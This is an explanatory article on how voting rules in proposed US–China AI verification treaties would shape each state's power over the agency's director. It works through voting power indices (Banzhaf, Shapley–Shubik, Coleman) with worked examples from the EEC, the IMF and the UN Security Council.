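# Measuring United States and Chinese voting power over the director of an AI verification body

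## The body, its director and the votes to be measured

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep to agreed limits on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. A director would run it, and member states would vote to appoint, renew or remove that director. Voting power is a member's ability to change the result of such a vote. It depends on the voting rule and on how votes are spread among members, and it can differ widely from a member's share of the votes. Researchers measure it with indices, the best known being the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices. They could use these to compare how far different rules would let the United States or China block a decision about the director, or pass one against the other's wishes.

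No international AI verification body existed in late 2026. That July, Accascina (2026) pointed out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no multilateral organisation had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, but only under voluntary agreements with the developers. In May, OpenAI vice president Chris Lehane spoke in favour of a US-led international organisation that would include China and be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Fox Business reported in *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

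The US and Chinese governments have begun with something much smaller than a verification body. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that they plan a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin think binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries will take a long time.

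### What the director would control

Verification lets a state accept limits on its own AI work with more confidence that others are accepting them too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as turning an agreement's goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. In a simple example from War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set amount of computation without declaring it in advance and letting it be monitored.

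Computing power is one of the most promising things to check, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), in part because frontier systems need so much of it. Inspectors could track the movement of chips, or manufacturers could build monitoring into them. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines special-purpose hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without exposing private data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at a conceptual or early negotiating stage and notes that they rely on technical mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that nobody has yet developed to the standard a treaty would need.

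*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from September 2025, describes the institution in more detail. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Under the treaty, an International Superintelligence Agency would enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. States would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before starting them, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. They would also keep any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors in a declared facility, and update a register of those clusters at least every ninety days.

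The Director-General would head the agency's technical staff and could create or disband its divisions. Staff proposals to change technical definitions and safeguards would go to the council through the Director-General. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General could also act alone to immediately change the computing thresholds, the cluster size that states must declare or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

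A state under inspection would be giving sensitive information to a director it may not have chosen. If the director favoured its rival, the staff might inspect its data centres more closely than the rival's, or a confidential disclosure might leak abroad. The drafters accept that prospective members might not trust the agency to stay free of the "controlling influence of its most powerful member(s)".

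Independence also matters to states with no frontier laboratories. The United States and China can check a director's findings with their own satellites and intelligence services, but most other countries can't. If those countries stopped believing the director, they would have little else to rely on. Accascina compares their position to that of countries without nuclear programmes, which receive assurance from a nuclear inspection system that none of them could have built alone.

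### Two drafts and their councils

Under the September draft, an Executive Council of fifteen chooses the director. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) hold designated seats, and all the treaty's members elect the other ten for two-year terms to represent the world's regions. Under the voting clauses, which the book's website also carries separately as *Article III*, each council member has one vote, two-thirds must agree to appoint or recall a Director-General, and a simple majority decides everything not otherwise listed. A meeting needs two-thirds of the council present.

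The text does not say whether "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all fifteen members or of those who vote. The worked example of the fifteen-seat council uses the first, stricter reading, under which a motion needs ten votes. Under the second, seven votes would be enough if only ten members voted. These counts and all the power figures for the council are calculated from the clauses, not supplied by the drafters.

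Most of this design follows precedent. The September draft's commentary traces the agency's three organs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the council's composition and voting procedures to the IAEA. The permanent members get seats because the same five countries were the original nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the drafters think would probably have failed without them. They wanted to show what controls might look like if many governments recognised the danger and saw a common interest in joining. They also mention a narrower alternative that would begin with the United States and China and add other states later.

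*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a second draft from November 2025, takes up that alternative. It is by members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligent AI. The draft proposes an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. All "proactive" decisions need consensus, and a proposal fails without it. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. As in the September draft, the council appoints a Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person.

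Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to a change. They leave room for the council to grow and take no position on who should join it. They also rely less on the central body than the September drafters do, since the United States and China would run their own verification in parallel. Training runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The directorship would therefore matter somewhat less, because neither country would have to take the director's word for what the other was doing. The post would still carry real power, because the Director-General would keep the thirty-day emergency powers, though any council member could stop a change from lasting longer.

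Existing organisations have used rules like these two to choose their heads. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists a two-thirds vote for the heads of the IAEA and the World Health Organization, and unanimity for the head of ITER, the international fusion project whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The overview is a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models, so it is more useful for finding examples than as an authority on them. It also describes the usual trade-off, in which a stricter rule makes decisions slower and harder to reach but makes joining safer by lowering the risk that a majority will exploit the states it outvotes.

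### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Suppose three members, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. A winning coalition is a set of members whose votes are enough to pass the motion under the rule. There are three:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would defeat the motion |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

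Each entry in the right-hand column is a swing, a case in which one member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A has three swings, while B and C have one each. B holds 49 times as many votes as C but is no more able to change the result, because either of them can complete a majority with A, and together they fall one vote short.

No coalition can win without A, so A has a veto. The blocking minority, the smallest number of opposing votes that defeats a motion, is 50. A can cast that many alone, but B and C can do so only by voting together, so neither B nor C has a veto.

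If the threshold rises to 67 votes and nothing else changes, A and C no longer win together. The only winning coalitions left are A with B and all three members together. B therefore gains a veto and C loses its only swing, although no member's share of the votes has changed.

Luxembourg was in C's position for years. In 1958 the Council of Ministers of the new European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. For Luxembourg's single vote to decide the matter, the other supporters would have had to hold exactly 11 votes. But the other five countries all had even numbers of votes, and no combination of even numbers adds up to 11. Luxembourg had about 6% of the votes and could never change the result. (Decisions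 that did not start from a Commission proposal also needed the support of four states, and there Luxembourg could matter as the fourth.)

When Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined, the governments changed this by giving Luxembourg a second vote, as *Voting in the European Union* recounts. The total rose to 58 votes and the threshold to 41, so Luxembourg's share fell to about 3.4%. Its power nevertheless increased, because the four largest states now had ten votes each, and Luxembourg could supply the one vote they needed to reach the threshold. A delegation judging by its share of the votes would have wrongly concluded that it had lost influence.

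The same error is easy to make about an AI council. Under the September draft, each of the fifteen members, including the United States, would have one vote. These equal shares don't measure how often any member could decide an appointment, or how much a group of allies could achieve by voting together.

### Appointment, renewal and removal

A council that chooses a director votes on appointment, renewal and removal. Blocking an appointment leaves the post vacant or filled by an acting head. Blocking a renewal ends the director's tenure, and blocking a removal keeps the director in place.

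| Vote | Result if the motion fails | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A vacancy or an acting head | Two-thirds | Consensus |
| Renewal | The director leaves after four years | No specific rule | Consensus, if renewal counts as "proactive" |
| Removal | The director stays | Two-thirds | Consensus, if removal counts as "proactive" |

A vacancy would damage either proposed body. Technical proposals reach the council through the Director-General, who alone has the emergency power to tighten a threshold. While the office was empty, the limits would stay the same as training methods improved. Article III of each draft has no rule for an acting head, so it is unclear who, if anyone, could use those powers in the meantime. A state that wanted weak inspections could therefore gain by rejecting every candidate. Threatening to do so might be enough, since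 the threat would give it a say over who stood and what they promised.

Each power can use a veto over appointments to defend against capture, which here means one power installing or removing a director over its rival's opposition. The veto prevents capture at the appointment stage because neither power can install its own candidate alone. However, every director must then be acceptable to both of the states that the body most needs to inspect, and the candidate acceptable to both may be the one least likely to challenge either.

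Renewal puts the pressure on a serving director. Both drafts allow a second four-year term, so a director who wants one knows from the first day when the vote will come and who could defeat it. Any group large enough to block renewal can end the director's tenure without making an accusation or assembling a majority. That gives the director a reason to go easy on its members, perhaps most of all in the fourth year. The pressure disappears in the second term because the director can't serve a third.

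The September draft does not say whether renewing a director's term counts as a new appointment or as one of the "other decisions", and the strength of the pressure on the director would depend on which it is. A new appointment needs ten votes, so six opponents can block it. Other decisions need only eight votes, so blocking one takes eight opponents. Half a sentence in the draft could settle the question, and a director's independence in the first term might depend on the answer.

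A removal vote favors the incumbent director. A government that resents a finding against it needs a winning coalition to remove the director, while its opponents need only a blocking minority to prevent that. The power to block therefore protects the director's independence in a removal vote, although it threatens that independence at appointment and renewal. A higher threshold for every vote would make the director harder to appoint and reappoint, but also harder to dismiss mid-term.

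That protection covers bad directors as well as good ones. If the November draft requires consensus for recall, a director who consistently favoured China or the United States could stay for as long as that country objected to removal. But the draft's articles on definitions and on the council do not explain what makes a decision "proactive". If recall falls outside the term, the draft provides no rule for it, and one of the two powers might claim the right to dismiss the director alone. A power index cannot settle which reading is correct, because calculating one requires a known voting rule.

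### Earlier uses of power indices

Four searches in late 2026, two of a preprint archive and two of the wider web, found no published work that applies a voting power index to a real or proposed AI body. The searches may have missed something, but the gap fits the state of the field. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves open which decisions an international AI institution should make and how it should make them, and lists both as subjects for future work. An index can't be applied without a proposed voting rule, and the two draft treaties appeared only in 2025.

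The closest applications concern older institutions. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) and *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) both treat the Council's present rule as a combination of several voting games. A double-majority rule in an AI body would have to be treated the same way. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) studies the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, whose members have unequal numbers of votes.

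The UN Security Council is the closest match in membership to the September draft's council, since both have the same five permanent members and ten elected ones. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe 2026) reports that a permanent member of the Security Council has about 10 times the power of an elected member by the Banzhaf index and about 100 times by the Shapley–Shubik index. By the less common Deegan–Packel index, the ratio is 2.5. The permanent members have no vetoes in the September draft, so all fifteen members would have equal power by any of these indices. When members' positions differ, for example because some have vetoes or extra votes, the choice of index can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

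## How to calculate the indices

Every index is easy to work out by hand for a body of three members. Suppose a motion needs three votes to pass, and A has two while B and C have one each. The winning coalitions are the same as in the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, so every index gives the same results for both bodies.

Each member either votes yes or doesn't, so a body of n members has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, including the one with nobody in it. Three members have eight:

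| Members voting yes | Votes | Result | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Fails | |
| B | 1 | Fails | |
| C | 1 | Fails | |
| A | 2 | Fails | |
| B and C | 2 | Fails | |
| A and B | 3 | Passes | A, B |
| A and C | 3 | Passes | A, C |
| A, B and C | 4 | Passes | A |

All the indices are calculated from these swings, of which A has three and B and C have one each. The indices differ in what the number of swings is divided by and in whether some swings count for more than others.

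### The Banzhaf measure and the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome when every other member is equally likely to vote either way. The other members can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different ways, and each of the member's swings matches exactly one of them. This gives the formula:

Banzhaf measure = the member's swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

With three members, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is 4. A's measure is 3/4, because A's vote matters unless B and C both vote no. B's is 1/4, because B's vote matters only when A votes yes and C votes no. C's is also 1/4.

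The Banzhaf index turns the same swings into shares:

Banzhaf index = the member's swings ÷ the swings of all members

There are five swings, so A's index is 3/5 and B's and C's are 1/5 each. The three Banzhaf measures add up to 5/4, which is more than 1 because two voters can be decisive in the same vote. For example, when A and B vote yes and C votes no, A and B could each have changed the result.

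*Voting in the European Union* traces the method to Lionel Penrose, an English psychiatrist and mathematician who was studying a hypothetical division of votes in the UN General Assembly in 1946. His work attracted little attention until John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently published a similar analysis in 1965. Many researchers now name the measure after both men.

Penrose also showed that a member's chance of ending up on the winning side is 1/2 plus half its Banzhaf measure. This is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B. A member with no power still ends up on the winning side half the time, so a government will tend to overestimate its influence if it judges by how often it agrees with the result.

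A shortcut saves checking every winning coalition for swings. Any coalition that wins without a member also wins if that member joins, so a member's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include the member minus the number that don't. This equals twice the number that include the member minus the total number of winning coalitions. A belongs to all three winning coalitions, so it has 6 − 3 = 3 swings. B belongs to two, so it has 4 − 3 = 1.

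The shortcut also works for the European Economic Community's Council of 1958. Of its 64 possible coalitions, 14 could pass a Commission proposal. West Germany belonged to 12 of those 14, so it had (2 × 12) − 14 = 10 swings. The Netherlands belonged to ten and had six swings. Luxembourg belonged to seven, exactly half, so it had no swings.

### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different calculation in 1954. They imagined the members joining a coalition one at a time until it had enough votes to win. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member's votes turn the coalition from losing to winning.

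Three members can join a coalition in six orders. When A joins first, the second member to join completes the coalition. That member is B in one order and C in the other. In the remaining four orders, A joins second or third and completes it. A's index is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, because fifteen members can join in more than a trillion of them. The usual formula goes back to the swings instead and gives each one a weight:

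Weight of a swing = (s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!

Here s is the number of members in the winning coalition, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number (0! is 1). The s − 1 members who joined before the swing member could have joined in (s − 1)! orders, and the n − s members who join afterwards could do so in (n − s)! orders. A's swings with B alone and with C alone each have a weight of 1/6, and A's swing in the coalition of all three has a weight of 2/6. The three weights add up to 4/6.

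The index is also the average probability that a member's vote matters when all members vote yes with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the Banzhaf index, each member tosses a fair coin instead. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) sets out both interpretations. A strong candidate for director might have a p of 0.9 and a weak one a p of 0.2. A's vote matters with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3 over all values of p. B's vote matters with probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/6.

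The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can differ greatly in a body with one large member and many small ones. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* gives an example in which one member has 20% of the votes, the others share the rest equally, and a motion needs half the votes to pass. With 200 small members, the large member has a Banzhaf index of 97.74% and a Shapley–Shubik index of 24.88%.

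If every small member votes by coin toss, their yes votes nearly always come to about 40% of the total. A proposal then fails without the large member's 20% and passes with it, so the large member decides almost every vote. If members instead join a coalition in random order, the large member is equally likely to arrive at any point. It completes the coalition only if the small members ahead of it hold between 30% and 50% of the votes. This happens about a quarter of the time, because that range is a quarter of the small members' combined 80%.

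### Coleman's three measures

Neither index separates the ability to stop a motion from the ability to pass one. The sociologist James Coleman did separate them. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper that later appeared as a book chapter in 1971, counted each coalition once and ignored the order in which its members joined. His three measures are:

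Power to prevent action = the member's swings ÷ the number of winning coalitions

Power to initiate action = the member's swings ÷ the number of losing coalitions

Chance of passage = the number of winning coalitions ÷ 2ⁿ

The same swings appear in the first two formulas because each can be read in two directions. When A leaves the coalition of A and B, a winning coalition becomes a losing one. When A joins B, the change goes the other way. The small body has three winning coalitions and five losing ones, which completes the set of results:

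| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf measure | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate action | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The chance of passage is 3/8. It is not in the table because it describes the rule as a whole rather than any single member.

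A's power to prevent action is 1 because A has a veto. Its power to initiate action is only 3/5, since it can't rescue a motion that nobody else supports. (Each member's power to initiate action happens to equal its Banzhaf index here, but only because this body has five losing coalitions and also five swings.)

Coleman used the chance of passage to argue that the UN Security Council's rules had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made this worse. The original Council had eleven members, and a substantive decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. At least two of the six elected members therefore had to agree, which could happen in 57 ways, so 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions were winning, or 2.8%. The present Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, including the same five. At least four of its ten elected members must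 therefore agree, which can happen in 848 ways, so 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions are winning, or 2.6%.

Coleman's measures have a simple link to the Banzhaf measure. Multiplying the power to prevent action by the chance of passage cancels the number of winning coalitions and leaves the member's swings divided by 2ⁿ. The Banzhaf measure divides the same swings by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half as large. Therefore:

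Banzhaf measure = 2 × chance of passage × power to prevent action

The Banzhaf measure equals 2 × chance of passage × power to prevent action, which is 2 × 3/8 × 1 = 3/4 for A and 2 × 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4 for B. Counting losing coalitions instead of winning ones shows that the measure also equals 2 × (1 − chance of passage) × power to initiate action.

Under any one rule, all three measures rank the members in the same order. *Voting in the European Union* uses this to reject the claim that the Banzhaf index reflects only the power to block. A member's power to prevent action equals its power to initiate action if half of all coalitions win. The further the share of winning coalitions falls below half, the more the power to prevent action exceeds the power to initiate it. In 1958, West Germany's ten swings gave it a power to prevent action of 10/14, about 71%, but a power to initiate action of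 10/50, or 20%.

### What disappears when the scores add up to 1

Dividing each member's swings by the total number of swings makes members easy to compare, but it removes the information about blocking. Suppose three members have one vote each. A motion needs two votes under a simple majority and all three under consensus. Each member's share of the swings is one third under both rules, even though a single member can block a motion only under consensus.

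| Measure, the same for each member | Simple majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Power to prevent action | 1/2 | 1 |
| Power to initiate action | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Chance of passage | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Moving from majority rule to consensus gives each of the three members a veto, but their Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices stay at one third each because the members are identical. The Banzhaf measure falls by half, because a member's vote now matters only when both of the others vote yes, which happens half as often as a split between them. Someone comparing voting rules for a director by these three scores alone could easily miss that one of the rules contains vetoes.

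The same effect occurs in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The United States holds 16.49% of the votes on its Board of Governors, enough to veto the important decisions that need 85%. According to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, the United States' Banzhaf index falls from 23.26% at a threshold of 50%, where it has no veto, to 2.90% at a threshold of 85%. Japan, China and Germany also score 2.90% at the higher threshold, although each has at most 6.14% of the votes and cannot block a decision alone.

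Japan and the United States tie because, when every coalition is equally likely, almost all the coalitions that reach 85% only just reach it, and would fail without Japan as well as without the United States. Dividing by the total did not cause the tie, since it leaves the ratios between members unchanged. The rounded scores imply that Japan's power to prevent action is above 99%, while that of the United States is exactly 100%. The index does not preserve the level of those scores, so a reader who sees only "2.90%" cannot tell that it stands for near-certain blocking.

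For a vote on a director, it is therefore safer to report the power to prevent action, the power to initiate action and the chance of passage together. Readers can then calculate all the other measures except the Shapley–Shubik index from these three.

### Counting coalitions in a larger body

A council of fifteen has 32,768 possible coalitions, and an ordinary computer can check them all almost instantly. The IMF's 191 members have about 3 × 10⁵⁷, which no computer could list. A running table avoids listing them by recording only how many coalitions have each vote total, not which members are in them.

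The table starts with one coalition, the empty one, which has zero votes. Each new member adds a row. If the member has w votes, each entry in the new row is the entry directly above it plus the entry w places to the left of that one. The first number counts the coalitions without the new member, and the second counts those it joins.

| Vote total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
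| After adding B (1 vote) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding C (1 vote) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding A (2 votes) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last row has 2 + 1 = 3 coalitions with at least three votes, which matches the number of winning coalitions in the full list.

Counting a member's swings requires a row that leaves that member out. For A, this is the row after adding C. A has a swing when the other members of a coalition have at least one vote, so that A's two votes are enough to reach the quota, but fewer than three, so that they fall short without A. Two coalitions have a total of one vote and one has a total of two, so A again has three swings.

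The same table can be used for every member. To take out a member with w votes, one can work from left to right along the last row, subtracting from each entry the entry w places to the left in the new row. Taking out B turns 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. B has a swing only when the others have exactly two votes, and the new row has one such coalition. The zero at the end is a sign that the subtraction worked, because A and C can't reach four votes.

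The Shapley–Shubik index weights coalitions by their number of members, so the table also needs a separate set of rows for each coalition size. Similarly, a rule with two tests needs a running total for each test.

This method is the same as multiplying out an algebraic expression. If we write (1 + x) for B, (1 + x) for C and (1 + x²) for A, the product is 1 + 2x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴, and its coefficients are the last row of the table. Mathematicians call such an expression a generating function. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* notes that Steven Brams and Paul Affuso developed methods of this kind in 1976, in the same work that identified Luxembourg's lack of power.

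This method greatly reduces the computation needed for the IMF. Its members have about five million votes in total, so the table needs about five million columns and 191 rounds of addition, or roughly a billion steps.

The Python package power-bdd, used in both the IMF study and the study of European enlargement, can calculate the indices. It represents the voting rule as a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of yes and no votes that merges branches with the same possible endings. Its running time depends mainly on the number of members and the size of the threshold. Checking every coalition instead takes about twice as long for each member added.

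Simulation can estimate the indices when exact counting is too difficult. For the Banzhaf measure, a program repeatedly picks yes or no at random for every member and records how often changing a given member's vote would change the result. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it repeatedly shuffles the members and records whose vote completes a winning coalition when they join in that order. With ten thousand trials, an estimate of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.004, and reducing that to 0.0004 takes a million trials.

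Simulation works well when members tend to vote together, but poorly when few coalitions satisfy the voting rule. If a council of fifteen members requires consensus, only one of the 32,768 possible coalitions wins. Ten thousand random trials would have about a 74% chance of missing it, leaving the program with no winning coalitions from which to estimate the power to prevent action. Exact counting is easier and more reliable for a council of that size.

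### Checks that catch mistakes

Most errors in these calculations come from using the wrong threshold or giving a member the wrong number of votes. If there are 16 votes, "more than half" means nine and "at least half" means eight. A few checks catch many of the other errors.

The Shapley–Shubik indices must add up to 1, because exactly one member completes the coalition in each order. The Banzhaf indices must also add up to 1, but this is a weaker check, because they will do so even if every count of swings is wrong, as long as the program divides each count by the total.

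Members with identical positions must have identical scores, and under a single weighted rule a member with more votes must never score below one with fewer. Each member's number of swings must also be odd if the number of winning coalitions is odd, and even if it is even, because the shortcut subtracts the number of winning coalitions from a doubled number, which is always even. The small body had three winning coalitions and swings of 3, 1 and 1, all odd. The 1958 Council had fourteen winning coalitions and swings of 10, 6 and 0, all even.

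Finally, a member's power to prevent action must equal 1 if that member has a veto, and must be below 1 otherwise. A member has a veto if all the others together could not pass a motion without it. It is best to compare the exact counts of swings and winning coalitions, since rounding could bring Japan's score at the IMF up to 1 even though Japan has no veto.

### Influence over the result or a share of a prize

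The choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik approaches depends partly on what "power" means. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover distinguish power as influence over an outcome from power as an expected share of a fixed prize. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* explains that they associate the Banzhaf approach with influence and the Shapley–Shubik index with a share of the prize.

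A vote on a director is mainly a question of influence, because there is only one post and the result applies to every member, including those who voted against. The Banzhaf measure shows how often a member could change the result, and Coleman's measures separate its power to block a candidate from its power to get one approved.

The prize matters if members bargain over something they can divide. Suppose A, B and C also had to agree on how to share six deputy posts. The Shapley–Shubik index would give A an expected four and the others one each. The index could also help to estimate what a vote is worth to an outsider. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) describes an outsider who will pay up to a fixed sum for a motion to pass and knows nothing about the members' views. The cheapest plan is to buy the smallest winning coalition. In the small body,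 that means A and either B or C, so A's vote should be worth at least half the money. A government offering aid or trade concessions in return for support for its candidate would face a similar calculation.

The two indices usually rank members' power in the same order, even when they give different values for it. Under a single weighted rule, the order is always the same. Under combined rules it can differ, and the enlargement study found a rare case of this among the European Union's members.

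Mathematicians have also tried to choose between the two indices with axioms, by proving that each index is the only one to satisfy a particular list of conditions. However, Abizadeh and Vetta point out that nobody has justified all the conditions on either list, so the proofs do not show which index a council should use.

### Do the indices treat vetoes correctly?

A more modest approach is to set conditions that any reasonable measure should meet and reject the measures that fail. Abizadeh and Vetta do this for vetoes, using five conditions they call postulates. They test the Banzhaf measure, the Shapley–Shubik index and their own Recursive Measure.

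The Recursive Measure gives members credit for contributing to a result they could not have changed alone. If three members with one vote each pass a motion 3–0 by simple majority, no single vote was decisive, so every member scores zero for that vote on the Banzhaf measure. The Recursive Measure is based on what would happen if one of the three switched sides. There are three possible 2–1 votes, and each member would be decisive in two of them, so each scores 2/3 for the unanimous vote. Larger majorities require several rounds of this calculation. A member's final score is its average over all the ways the body could vote, with zero whenever it is on the losing side.

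In the body with two, one and one votes, this gives A a score of 5/6. A is decisive in six of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes and gets 2/3 when everyone votes no, so its score is 6⅔ divided by 8. B is decisive in two combinations and gets 1/2 when everyone votes yes and 1/3 when everyone votes no, so its score is 2⅚ divided by 8, which is 17/48, or about 0.35.

In the test, a "dictator" (a member who decides every vote alone) scored 1 on all three measures.

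| Condition | Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index | Recursive Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc that includes a veto holder has no more power than its members had separately, added together | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The same, for blocs in which every member has a veto | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| If some coalition of k members can win, a veto holder has at least 1/k of a dictator's power | Fails | Passes | Passes |
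| The same, for winning coalitions in which every member has a veto | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Adding a new member with a veto does not change the ratio between other members' power when they vote yes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

All four of the Banzhaf measure's failures occur when three members decide by consensus. Each member scores 1/4, which is less than a third of a dictator's power. If the three form a bloc, it scores 1, more than their combined 3/4 as separate members. The Shapley–Shubik index fails the first condition in the body whose members have two, one and one votes. A and B score 2/3 and 1/6 separately, or 5/6 in total, but as a bloc they have three votes, can pass anything and score 1.

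The conditions on blocs are not very convincing. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that an extra member adds nothing to the blocking ability of a bloc that already has a veto, but that member may add a great deal to the bloc's ability to pass motions. A cannot appoint a director alone, but A and B can when they act as one, and it seems reasonable for a measure to record that as a gain. Adding up the separate Banzhaf measures is also a problem, because members can be decisive in the same vote, so the sum is not the probability of any event.

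The minimum for veto holders is more intuitive, but the Banzhaf measure fails it for a good reason. Under consensus, a member's vote changes the result only if everyone else votes yes, and the chance of that shrinks quickly as the body grows. The low score correctly measures how often the member's vote will change the result. It misleads only readers who take it as a measure of how secure the member is against decisions it opposes.

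The fifth condition is the strongest, because it is not obvious why adding a veto holder who can block everyone equally would help A more than B. Suppose a new member, D, joins with five votes and the threshold rises to eight. A and B then have Shapley–Shubik indices of 5/12 and 1/12, so A's power rises from four times B's to five times. The ratio stays at three under the Banzhaf measure. Felsenthal and Machover rejected the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence because of such results, though they are less of a problem for an index of expected prizes.

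The original condition, however, compared members' total power. Abizadeh and Vetta changed it to look separately at votes for and against because, they argue, a new veto may reduce the importance of yes votes more for some members than for others. The Recursive Measure fails the original condition in this example, because it gives A about 2.35 times B's total power before D joins and about 2.58 times afterwards. Abizadeh and Vetta also reject an older condition on veto holders' shares, which the Shapley–Shubik index passes and the Recursive Measure does not, because they think it concerns the price of votes. Their reasons for both decisions are plausible, but their measure's perfect score is less impressive because they also chose and revised the tests.

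Partial credit helps decide who shares responsibility for a past vote. A government choosing a voting rule instead needs to know whether its vote could stop a director it opposes or install one it supports, and Coleman's measures show this directly. His measure of the power to prevent action also meets all five conditions for an ordinary veto. Under it, every veto holder scores 1, no bloc can score more, and adding a veto holder does not change the ratios between the other members' scores.

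## Consensus and two-thirds votes in a fifteen-seat council

If every state on the council votes independently, the United States and China have the same power as any other state with the same voting rights, and the results depend only on the voting rule.

### From two members to fifteen

The council that Scher and colleagues propose would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Of the four possible coalitions, only the one containing both countries wins. Each country's vote changes the outcome only when the other votes yes, which gives it one swing and a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. Its power to prevent action is 1. Its power to initiate action is 1/3, since joining the other country turns one of the three losing coalitions into a winning one. A proposal has a 1/4 chance of passing.

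With two members, the choice of rule makes no difference. More than half of two votes is two votes, and two-thirds of two, rounded up, is also two. That changes if a third state joins, which the draft allows. Two of the three votes would then be enough under either majority rule, so China and the new member could outvote the United States, or the United States and the new member could outvote China. Consensus would prevent both, at the price of giving the new member a veto as well. (The two majority rules first differ with five members, when a simple majority needs three votes and a two-thirds majority needs four.)

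If fifteen members decide by consensus, only one of the 32,768 possible coalitions wins. Each member's power to prevent action is still 1, but the chance of passage falls to 1/32,768. As in the three-member example, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices do not show the vetoes, because both are 1/15 for every member, as they would be under a simple majority.

The figure of 1/32,768 assumes that each member votes by coin toss, so it doesn't predict how often fifteen governments would agree. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a candidate, all fifteen would accept 46% of the time. If that chance were 80%, all fifteen would accept 3.5% of the time, and at least ten would accept 94% of the time.

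### Ten votes out of fifteen

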